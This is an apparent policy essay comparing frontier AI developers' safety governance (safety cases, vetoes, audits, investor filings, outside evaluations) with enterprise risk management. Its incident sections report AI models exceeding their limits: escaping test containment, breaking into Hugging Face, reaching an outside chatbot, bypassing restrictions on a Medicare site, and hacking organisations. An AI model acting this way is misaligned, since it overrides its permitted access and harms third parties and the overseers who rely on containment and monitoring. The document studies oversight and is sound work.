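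### A veto for each reviewer

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter process for training, which requires written safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation, as a goal to work towards. The company called its proposals early guidelines and said it was still developing a framework to codify them.

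OpenAI's AI training safety guidelines contain all three parts of the usual split between owning, challenging and auditing risks, as 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The senior leaders of a training run are directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews take this into account. Someone else writes a dissent report to identify weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. Auditors get enough access to check whether the safety case is true, and the Safety and Security Committee can also see the safety case.

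A head or vice-president of research, the head of safety, and the chief scientist then review the case. Each can veto the run, so the head of safety can block it even though the other two reviewers lead research. This is a big change from the Safety Advisory Group, whose objection leaders can override.

In an invented example, each reviewer has a 50% chance of noticing a serious flaw and stopping the run. With one reviewer, half of the flawed runs go ahead. With three who judge independently and can each stop the run, one in eight goes ahead (0.5³ = 0.125). The real improvement would probably be smaller, because three people who read the same document tend to miss the same things. The dissent report is meant to reduce this overlap by giving them a second document to read.

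OpenAI said it was putting the guidelines into practice internally. They cover training runs, so they don't replace the older rules on who approves a release. The public hasn't seen a dissent report or learned of a veto.

Challenge also depends on whether employees feel able to object. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who responded with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as they used to. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. This is one side of a dispute, and the three had an obvious reason to be upset. But if even some of their colleagues are now afraid to object, the next dissent report could understate their concerns.

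The researchers addressed their letter to the three bodies that they say are responsible for overseeing safety: the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and a Mission Advisory Council. Neither the Preparedness Framework's decision-making rules nor the legal framework's allocation of responsibility gives the council a role, so the two documents together do not fully list those meant to oversee safety.

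### SaferAI's zeros

Stelling and colleagues divided risk governance into decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, culture, and transparency. Across the twelve frameworks they scored as of October 2025, the median score was 0% for each of three standard arrangements: an executive risk officer, a risk committee of managers, and a central risk function.

At least seven of the twelve companies must have scored zero on each arrangement, because the median was zero and the median of twelve marks is halfway between the sixth and seventh lowest. Only Anthropic had anything like an executive risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer covers one policy on catastrophic risk, which is a narrower role than that of a bank's chief risk officer, who covers all of the bank's risks, including fraud and floods.

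Anthropic's score of 50% for clear risk owners seems about right, because the company names who approves the whole assessment but not who owns the risk from biological weapons. OpenAI's subject leaders became public after the scoring, in a statement to a news site, so they would not count towards a score based only on frameworks.

According to the study's summary, seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit, although the count is inconsistent within the paper. If seven is right, the median is zero here too.

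A zero on audit means different things at different companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, or their parent companies, are publicly listed and almost certainly have internal auditors. (Their disclosures to investors about board oversight are a separate source of evidence.) Microsoft states in its 2025 framework that the framework is covered by the company's usual internal audit. But it is unclear whether auditors who spend their time on accounts and data protection have ever examined a decision to release a model. At a younger private company, a zero could mean that there are no internal auditors.

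OpenAI will have at least part of this structure, because the restructuring agreements require its for-profit company to have an Audit & Risk committee of independent directors. But the Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board, so if OpenAI kept one register for all its risks, the entries on lawsuits and bioweapons might go to different boards. COSO's portfolio view of risk requires considering the two together, and nobody has said publicly which committee would do that.

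### Reviews from outside

Anthropic has strengthened outside review since SaferAI scored it. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, even if managers see no need for one, and to approve the choice of reviewers. The Trust is also entitled to regular briefings.

Under Anthropic's policy, a reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers get the report with almost nothing removed. They can publicly criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct, as long as they leave out confidential details. METR's researchers had less freedom when they reviewed the August report, because Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing their review.

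The Trust may ask for a private review, so the public might never learn that the Trust had doubts. Reviews can also come late. Reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, so their verdict could arrive 37 days after the directors receive the report. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to have the review done before the board's, and that it may require this later.

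The policy also provides for a third party to review, roughly once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This is the closest thing in either company's framework to an external audit of the safety policy, rather than a test of a model. The review covers procedure and not outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that the right people had signed a Risk Report without checking whether the report was correct. Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the result. It also promises regular internal reviews, but doesn't say who does them or whether those people are independent of the officer.

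An older example comes from October 2024, when Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed its first year and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second lapse was more serious because it could make a model look safer than it was, though Anthropic thought the risk of a large error was low. Anthropic addressed the lateness partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, since rushing had made the tests worse. That reason is plausible, but an independent auditor would at least have asked whether Anthropic could hire more testers instead.

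OpenAI commits to less review of its procedures. In its legal framework, it says it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. Not For Private Gain contrasts this with a firmer promise in the Preparedness Framework, but that promise also applies only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants outside testing and such testing is available and feasible. In practice, OpenAI has gone beyond this wording. In November 2026, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research groups would work on site. Their role is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not to audit who approved what.

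### What internal auditors could examine

An internal auditor wouldn't need to know whether the risk from biological weapons is really "low". Auditors at a hospital don't perform surgery, but they can find out whether the surgeons counted the instruments. Both companies have published rules that leave records behind, and an auditor could check the rules against the records:

| Published rule | What an auditor could pull | What would count as a failure |
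|---|---|---|
| OpenAI sets the test scores that suggest a threshold before it runs the tests | The dated scores and the test logs | A score that changed after the results came in |
| OpenAI's training team answers the dissent report | The report, the reply and the start date of the run | A reply written after training had begun |
| OpenAI's staff pause the activity if they can't clear a most serious alert within 30 minutes | Alert and shutdown times | An uncleared alert and a job that kept running |
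| Anthropic keeps its filters for weapons questions in place | Settings and logs for every route into its models | A route with no filter, or no logs |
| Anthropic updates the board each quarter on possible breaches | The list of reports from staff and the board's papers | A report that never reached the board |
| Anthropic's board and Trust approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors | Early drafts and notes of the decision | A comparison that drove the decision but never went to a vote |

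The check on filters might have found the eleven-month gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. A review of procedures would probably have missed it, because everyone could have signed the right forms during the gap. But Anthropic had overlooked those platforms when it assessed the risk, so the auditor would have needed to draw up a separate list of routes into the models.

The auditors would also need to report to someone who didn't make the decisions they were checking. At Anthropic that rules out the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, which leaves the board or the Trust. At OpenAI the obvious choice is the Safety and Security Committee. An audit team would give the committee's part-time members a source of information independent of management.

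## What do filings to investors add?

A company that sells shares to the American public has to tell investors what could go wrong and how its board oversees risk. These filings may therefore describe a company-wide risk programme that a safety framework leaves out. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, tells shareholders that it carries out a company-wide risk assessment every year. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 gives little sign of this. But Alphabet's description of the assessment doesn't mention severe harm from AI models. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, wrote at length about risk in its filing, mainly to warn investors that they could lose money.

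### What companies must tell investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires three documents that bear on risk management:

| Document | When a company files it | What it must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement (Form S-1) | Before it first sells shares to the public | The main things that make the shares a risky investment |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Every year | The same, brought up to date, plus how the company manages threats to its own computer systems |
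| Proxy statement | Before the annual meeting of shareholders | The board's role in overseeing risk |

The proxy statement is the best place to look for evidence of enterprise risk management, because a board describing its role will almost always mention what managers report to it. But the SEC doesn't require a company to have a formal risk programme or to publish a list of the risks its board discusses.

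The cybersecurity rule is more specific and requires a company to tell investors whether it handles cyber threats as part of its overall risk management. For an AI developer, the rule covers theft of a model, but not a customer's use of the model to break into someone else's network.

A statement to investors is a company's own statement, the lowest grade of evidence, but a false one can be very expensive for the company. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a misleading registration statement and recover losses up to the offering price, usually without showing that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic (2026) announced that its offering came to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. California's fines for misleading the public about a safety framework are far smaller.

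Investors can sue only over facts that matter to the value of their shares, and nobody checks most of those facts in advance. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Outside auditors examine a company's accounts, but not its description of how the board oversees risk.

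### Alphabet's yearly assessment

In Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board describes "an annual company-wide risk assessment". It is meant to show directors how managers identify, assess and manage critical risks, and what they are doing to reduce them. That would be hard without a list of risks, ratings and plans for reducing them, so Alphabet probably has something like a risk register. It's less clear whether anyone updates it between assessments, which matters because the industry changes a lot in a year.

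Alphabet also tells shareholders who oversees what. The last column below is an outsider's guess at where harm from an AI model could fit.

| Overseer | Risks it covers | Harm from a model that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Full board | Strategy, new products, major lawsuits and regulation, privacy and cybersecurity | The release of a model that turns out to be dangerous |
| Risk and Compliance Committee | Legal, policy, reputational and operational risks | A customer's misuse of a model, or a breach of California's law |
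| Audit Committee | Finance, infrastructure, reliability and business continuity | A model that disrupts Google's own data centres |

Alphabet has a new Risk and Compliance Committee, whose charter it adopted on 22 October 2025. Under the charter, three independent directors meet at least four times a year. They can see all of Alphabet's records, question any employee and hire their own advisers. They also review whether the company has enough people working on risk, and can recommend that the board approve the appointment of risk executives. The chair, Roger Ferguson, is a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, so he is presumably familiar with banks' risk registers.

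The charter doesn't mention AI, but this is weak evidence that the committee ignores it, since "operational risks" could include almost anything a model does. In his letter to shareholders, Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, links the changes in the committees' charters to the issues generative AI raises.

It is harder to tell who at Alphabet would hear that a model might help someone build a weapon. Alphabet opposed a shareholder proposal on the board's oversight of AI, which went to a vote in June, partly on the grounds that the whole board is already responsible for "the strategic, execution, and human rights risks associated with AI". The Risk and Compliance Committee's charter excludes anything the board oversees directly. This risk could therefore go to the board as a strategic matter, to the committee as an operational one, or to both. Alphabet doesn't mention severe harm from models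 in the charter or in the proxy statement's section on risk oversight, so readers can't tell whether the yearly assessment covers the dangers in Google DeepMind's framework.

Other shareholders can't force Alphabet to be clearer because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold 52.7% of the votes. No proposal can pass unless at least one of them supports it. The proposals are still worth making because the board has to reply in public. The board's reply to this one is more specific about AI than its general description of risk oversight.

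SaferAI gave Google DeepMind a low score for governance. Someone who read Alphabet's filings as well as the framework would probably give Google DeepMind more credit for board oversight because of these arrangements. They would have no reason to give it more credit for managing the risk from biological weapons, because the filings don't connect the arrangements to that risk.

### Warning investors and assigning work

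Risk factors, the warnings a company gives investors, cover some of the same dangers as a register but aren't meant for managing them. If the invented bank listed its shares, its lawyers might write, "Interruptions to our payment systems could damage our reputation and reduce our revenue." That sentence would be just as true with peak load at 70% of capacity as at 90%, and the head of payment operations couldn't learn from it what to do. The bank's register would assign someone to add servers by the end of September.

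Companies also have different incentives when they write filings and risk registers. A company that leaves a warning out of a filing may face a lawsuit, so its lawyers have good reason to add one more, whereas an extra row in a register gives somebody extra work. The SEC discourages generic warnings, but they are still common. The length of a company's list of risk factors, which takes up about 14 pages of Alphabet's *Form 10-K* (2026), is therefore poor evidence of how well the company manages its risks.

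A company without a good register can get its risk factors wrong. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in Google+, its social network, had exposed users' private data. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Shareholders sued, arguing that it is misleading to warn that something might happen when it already has. An appeals court let part of the case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled it for $350 million in 2024. Senior people allegedly knew about the flaw, so a better register might not have helped. In a more ordinary case, the lawyers who draft the filing may not know what the engineers know, and they would learn it from a current register. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee now reviews what the company tells investors about the risks it oversees, so the same directors see both the internal reports and the public warnings.

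### Anthropic's 69,800 words

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the risk factors make up about 30% of the filing's 240,000 words. He accepts that Anthropic mentions catastrophic risk, lost jobs, rogue AI agents and the concentration of power, but criticizes it for treating each as a possible cost to the company. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation".

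He is right about the perspective, though it's mostly the one the law requires. Risk factors are supposed to explain why the shares might be a bad investment. Harm to other people counts if it could hurt the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers.

Chakravorti suggests that the public's costs may eventually reach shareholders anyway. Some will, but shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Suppose there were a 0.1% chance each year that one of its models caused $5 trillion of damage (both figures are invented). The expected cost to the world would be 0.1% of $5 trillion, or $5 billion a year. The expected loss to shareholders, even if the disaster wiped out the company, would be at most 0.1% of $965 billion, or about $1 billion a year. The company could therefore write a completely honest prospectus that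 counted only about a fifth of the expected damage, and that fraction would be smaller for a larger catastrophe.

A danger to the public can look like a benefit to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as putting self-improving AI at the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic treats models that automate research too well as one of its four main threats. A company-wide register could list both the risk to investors that this automation fails and the risk to everyone else that it succeeds too quickly, and somebody senior would have to decide which mattered more.

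Anthropic's unusual governance, which includes a trust that might put safety before profit, also appears in the filing as both a safeguard for outsiders and a hazard for shareholders. On the cover, Anthropic tells investors that it has to balance their financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But the filing also includes a group of risk factors headed "Risks Related to our Governance Structure".

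Some of Chakravorti's evidence is weaker than his main point. He maintains a public Register of AI Risks & Remedies with the charity Oxfam, and uses its 103 entries to find harms that Anthropic left out of its prospectus. His examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content. The Dutch case predates Anthropic's first model and the Kenyan work was for OpenAI, so neither is an obvious omission. Another example, that doctors and other professionals may lose skills when they depend on AI, is more relevant to Anthropic. Chakravorti says Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and the loss of skills not at all, although many of its customers use Claude for skilled work.

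His register also differs from one a company would keep. It ranks harms by severity, identifies who bore them and considers whether remedies are ready. This is useful, but an outsider can't make an Anthropic employee responsible for a risk or set a deadline for reducing it.

Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" explaining who checks the work that AI does and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, Anthropic must already report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has served the people it affects, and it could publish the statement then. Anthropic's Risk Reports already cover catastrophic harm to the public, so the statement would add most on everyday harms, which those reports exclude.

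Mowshowitz objects instead that Anthropic wants to sound like a normal company and has played down the danger "quite a lot". By his reading, the filing mentions the risk of human extinction briefly and "only in the passive voice", treats misaligned models mostly as an ordinary technical problem, and plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety. If he is right, the filing is less frank about catastrophe than the reports Anthropic publishes under its own policy, even though it is mandatory and carries the heaviest penalties for misleading readers. The difference may have more to do with audience than honesty, since fund managers and biosecurity experts want to know different things.

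### Who controls Anthropic's board

The filing does add public information about who can overrule Anthropic's managers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. On most other shareholder matters, the company's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The people who check a Risk Report are therefore somewhat less independent of the company's managers than the Trust's role alone would suggest.

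The founders' votes make Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, the exchange where it applied to list its shares. Such a company must have an independent audit committee but doesn't need a majority of independent directors. Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, doesn't require the audit committee to discuss how the company manages risk. Anthropic could still give the committee that task, or leave oversight of severe harm from models to the full board and the Trust, as its safety policy does now.

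The SEC requires companies to describe the board's role in risk oversight in proxy statements but not in registration statements, though many companies do so in both. Anthropic will have to publish a proxy statement before its first annual meeting as a listed company, probably in 2027. That should make it easier to tell whether Anthropic has a company-wide risk programme like Alphabet's, which its safety policy doesn't make clear. The most useful detail would be whether the same directors hear about lawsuits, security and biological weapons.

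### The other developers

Microsoft published its latest proxy statement on 21 October 2026, ahead of its annual meeting on 8 December. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* that Hugh Johnston, who chairs the audit committee, is leaving the board in December. His replacement may matter for AI, because Microsoft says its usual internal audit covers its safety framework, and internal auditors normally report to the audit committee. If they found that a team had released a model without the required tests, the new chair would probably be one of the first directors to know. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) includes risk factors but relies on the proxy statement for some governance information, so readers need both.

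Alphabet's arrangements do not show what other companies have told their investors. It remains an open question whether Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have a company-wide risk programme that covers severe harm from models, and which committee would receive the reports. Alphabet's example suggests that the committee will be easier to identify than the risks covered, since boards tend to describe their committees but seldom list the risks reported to them.

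OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a registration statement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company has put off its listing while it tries to raise up to $20 billion. OpenAI may have submitted a draft privately, since the SEC reviews drafts in confidence and doesn't require companies to publish them until 15 days before they start marketing the shares. A public filing could show which of OpenAI's two boards hears about severe harm from its models.

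## Do events show the published rules at work?

Events sometimes show the published rules at work. The clearest example is from August 2026, when OpenAI tightened its controls on a model because the model might have reached a published threshold for hacking ability. But a breach had already led OpenAI to stop some of its work, and OpenAI cited no published threshold for its next pause, in September. xAI launched a model in 2025 without the test results it had promised. Outside evaluators have also reported many serious problems without getting a specific public response from the companies.

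Events are the highest grade of evidence, but most public information about these events comes from the companies themselves. For example, nobody outside OpenAI can observe it stopping a training run.

| Case | Published rule | Did the rule trigger the response? | What the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses access to a long-running model, July 2026 | None that OpenAI cited | No, staff saw problems while using the model | An account of the pause |
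| OpenAI slows training, August 2026 | Critical threshold for cyberattacks | Partly | An announcement on 18 August and a technical report on 26 August |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September 2026 | None that OpenAI cited | No, an assumption in an internal safety case failed | An incident report within a week |
| xAI releases Grok 4, July 2025 | A promise to share test results | No | A model card about six weeks later |

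### Two reasons to slow down in August

The July pause is the simplest case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. This was a sensible decision, but OpenAI learned of the problem only because people were using the model, not from a risk indicator.

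The next day, OpenAI disclosed a more serious incident. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models had got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then decided job by job what could safely resume.

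No published threshold clearly required this. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework cover what a model can do, not whether it stays inside its test environment. The harm was also far below what the framework counts as severe. OpenAI says there that its thresholds target the worst harms, while its wider safety work covers many lesser ones. OpenAI's legal framework does cover loss of control, but OpenAI applies it mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. The model mainly responsible for the breach was for internal research only.

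On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks in its published Preparedness Framework. The framework requires work to stop at that level until the safeguards for development exist. OpenAI required its strictest security for all work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

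OpenAI gives both the breach and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but doesn't separate their effects. The first stoppages came before 7 August, so the breach must have caused them. OpenAI says it added the extra monitoring of Astra because of the finding. Either event could explain the two-week pause.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI strictly followed its rule. Some work on Astra continued because it met the new security requirements, but OpenAI had defined those requirements only in the weeks since the breach. Strict compliance would depend on whether the safeguards for a critical model were ready on 7 August or staff were still writing them.

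The breach also showed that any system that matches safeguards to capability can fail when the developer underestimates that capability. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Constantin this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. The invented bank would have the same problem if its meter showed load at 60% when it was really 85%. Customers could then lose their payments even if everyone followed the rules.

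OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Outsiders can understand this trigger because Sol is a public model. The requirement would probably have covered the model behind the breach, which OpenAI describes as comparable to Sol in scale. But staff still have to estimate an unreleased model's capability to decide whether it needs monitoring.

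### A warning that didn't reach the right people

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a failure of communication. In late May, an internal team saw a model getting unauthorised internet access. On 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident over related activity, but the leaders of the response didn't understand the wider significance of what the models were doing. They fixed the immediate faults and restarted the tests, and the models found new ways out.

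A risk register could have helped if the team had recorded its observation under a risk such as "a model escapes its test environment" and the risk's owner had read the entry. An incident log would have been a better place for the first report, because logs are updated daily and registers less often. The register would have been useful for prompting someone in June to check whether the risk was still as low as they had thought.

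OpenAI disclosed its part in the intrusion on 21 July, one day after connecting it to its own models and five days after Hugging Face announced it. METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the models' misbehaviour on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The breach therefore has some outside confirmation, which the pause lacks. Still, a company is less likely to invent a costly delay than to exaggerate a policy. OpenAI had commercial reasons not to delay its own models, and it says the security work brought great cost and delays.

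Anthropic did not pause. It told Axios that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By late September, Anthropic had admitted that its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Whether Anthropic should have stopped training depends on how the agents got out and how quickly the company fixed the problem. But a company's decision not to pause is clearly poor evidence that its safeguards are working.

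### The assumption that failed in September

On 20 September, a model that was supposed to be using a stored copy of the web reached an outside chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

OpenAI gave an unusual reason for the pause. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said its safety case for the run had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" and had also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did catch the breach within minutes.

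But detection was only useful if the run then stopped. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed, so the run continued until someone stopped it manually. The two assumptions that OpenAI quoted don't cover how quickly a run would stop after an alert. If the full safety case did cover this, that part of it failed too.

The episode is good evidence that OpenAI uses safety cases to make decisions. The company had written down what had to be true for training to be safe. When it found that part of this was false, it stopped more than the one run involved, and no capability indicator had to move first. Similarly, the bank might find that its standby data centre shared a power line with the main one and suspend new business until each had its own line, even though load was only 70%.

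Outsiders couldn't have predicted the pause, though, because they learned what the safety case assumed only after the assumption had failed. If OpenAI published the main conditions that would invalidate its judgement of a model's risks, even in general terms, readers could recognise when one occurred. OpenAI wouldn't need to describe its network, and an attacker would learn very little from a statement such as "the model has no live internet access".

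OpenAI did publish its conditions for resuming training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, then do more adversarial testing. Training resumed on 1 October, but not for the model that had reached the chatbot. OpenAI planned to replace that model with one from a new training run that included more alignment work.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the new arrangements, which keep training and evaluation offline. The company had also used its strongest models to attack the barriers, and they found ways to escape isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is reassuring that OpenAI looked for these weaknesses and disclosed them, but less so that so many remained after the work that followed the July breach.

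### Guidelines written during the pause

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, while the pause was still in force. They turn much of what the company had just done into a general rule. According to 卜, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected training runs if a new problem, such as a newly discovered security flaw, could invalidate a safety case.

A safety case has to cover three kinds of protection: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training includes checking the training tasks for flaws that would reward a model for cheating, and tracking whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Containment requires several layers of security and continuous attempts to break them. Monitoring must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and serious alerts must have a response deadline. OpenAI must also keep tamper-proof records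 of what its agents do, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

One of the new rules, which automatically pauses a run if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, might not have helped on 20 September. Somebody acknowledged that day's alert within three minutes, but the run continued. A rule that depends only on acknowledgement can therefore fail if the person who responds is slow to act. 日本時事新聞 describes an automatic stop that OpenAI has since added, which avoids this problem.

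The guidelines also call for OpenAI to investigate how training produced the behaviour after a serious case of misalignment, publish its conclusions and the changes it makes, and notify affected third parties as soon as possible. OpenAI had sometimes been much slower to notify them. In June, one of its agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

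OpenAI thinks full safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings surprises. That is a fair reason to expect mistakes in early safety cases. It also makes the rule on invalidated assumptions especially important, because OpenAI will probably need it again.

Other organisations were also still working out good practice. On 12 October, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need to meet new challenges, and described how it would work with industry to develop them. If AISI is right that some of the most urgent practices still need development, a developer could follow the industry's current practices faithfully and still be badly prepared.

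Earlier that month, AISI reported on security improvements to its own tests of dangerous capabilities and on the work that remained unfinished. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain, so OpenAI's models were not the only ones to exceed their instructions.

### xAI's late model card

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a final version on 20 August. The final version dropped thresholds that the draft had contained, though it did include the one-in-20 limit on answers to restricted queries. Between the two, in July, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite its promise to share test results.

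xAI could say that a draft didn't bind it. But it had also signed the Seoul commitments, under which it was supposed to have a published framework by February, so the lack of a final version was its own doing. And without test results at launch, nobody outside the company could tell whether Grok 4 had crossed any of the draft's thresholds. A threshold doesn't constrain a company much if the company keeps the measurement to itself.

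xAI published the model card on 20 August, about six weeks after the launch and on the same day as the final framework. The final framework changed the rules in the earlier draft, so readers could compare the results with the original thresholds only by going back to that draft. There may be an innocent explanation, such as one team finishing both documents together.

xAI has since done better at publishing. It issued a model card for Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and it had updated its framework again by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is unclear whether the newer framework restores what the final version of 2025 removed. Under California's law, a launch like Grok 4's, without a transparency report, could now lead to a fine.

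### What happens when outsiders find a problem

A few prominent cases can mislead, because companies and journalists choose which events to publicise. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* is more systematic. Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, then looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on the results.

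| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Significant findings without one | 154 |

Companies had publicly responded to 14% of the significant findings. This is more damaging because the study used the developers' own safety frameworks to decide which findings might be hazards, so a company can't easily dismiss those findings as outside the scope of its promises.

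However, the study counted a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. It would count no response if a developer fixed a flaw quietly or announced a new filter without mentioning the evaluators who had shown why it was needed.

This makes it hard to infer how often companies act. If they fixed 56% of significant problems and publicly credited the outside finding for a quarter of the fixes, the study would find a response rate of 0.56 × 0.25 = 14%. It would also find 14% if they fixed only 14% of the problems and always gave credit. Companies would have fixed four times as many problems in the first case, but the public record would look the same.

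Companies have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could draw attention to a flaw or invite a lawsuit. Those reasons are weaker once the evaluator has published the finding. A company could then usually say that it had dealt with the problem without revealing much more.

Governments didn't fill the gap. Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some way, and only one case involved binding action. The researchers contrast this with food, medicine, energy, transport and finance, which they say have established oversight bodies with stronger accountability. They recommend formal mechanisms for companies to respond to findings and fix problems, and for someone else to verify the fixes and follow up.

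An ordinary risk register would do part of this. When an evaluator reported that a filter was easy to bypass, the company would enter the finding against the relevant risk, give someone a deadline and record the fix. The company could then publish a yearly count of outside findings received, fixed and still open. The count would reveal no weaknesses and, if independently checked, would make the two imaginary industries easy to tell apart.

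### Evaluators inside the company

Independent evaluators could do that checking through an embedded assessment, which gives them access like an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Most outside evaluators have tested models through an external interface before release. These tests can show whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but not whether the developer's monitoring covers every training run.

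GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends that developers begin with at least three subjects: how they monitor AI agents inside the company, what those agents have permission to do, and how well aligned the models are. All three were relevant to OpenAI's problems that summer. The paper also calls for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way for evaluators to escalate serious concerns. Casper is also a co-author of this paper, so it isn't surprising that it addresses the gaps he found at Belfer.

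GovAI says that chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting such assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest in public. METR has begun this kind of work, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic. OpenAI announced four research groups in November, but it is not yet clear how much they have been able to examine. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can support independent assessments.

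METR's stay fell short of GovAI's proposal. METR's access was limited, the redactions were heavy, and the stay lasted a fixed period. It also examined the pace of research, which isn't one of GovAI's three priorities. Even so, METR got a much better view than a reader of Anthropic's documents could.

An embedded assessor could inspect a risk register if the company had one and agreed to show it. Employee-level access may not be enough, because most employees at a large firm never see the full register. The access agreement would have to explicitly include the register, the incident logs and the minutes of the committee that reviews the register. The company would also have to let assessors report that it had no register, if that was what they found.

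With that access, assessors could run fairly ordinary checks. They could choose 20 register entries at random, interview each risk owner and compare the safeguards on paper with the ones in operation. They could also start with a real warning, such as the one an OpenAI team saw in late May, and check whether it had reached the register and changed anyone's plans. The second check matters more because a company could tidy up 20 entries before the assessors arrived, but would find it much harder to invent months of decisions based on them.

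## Is ordinary enterprise risk management a fair standard?

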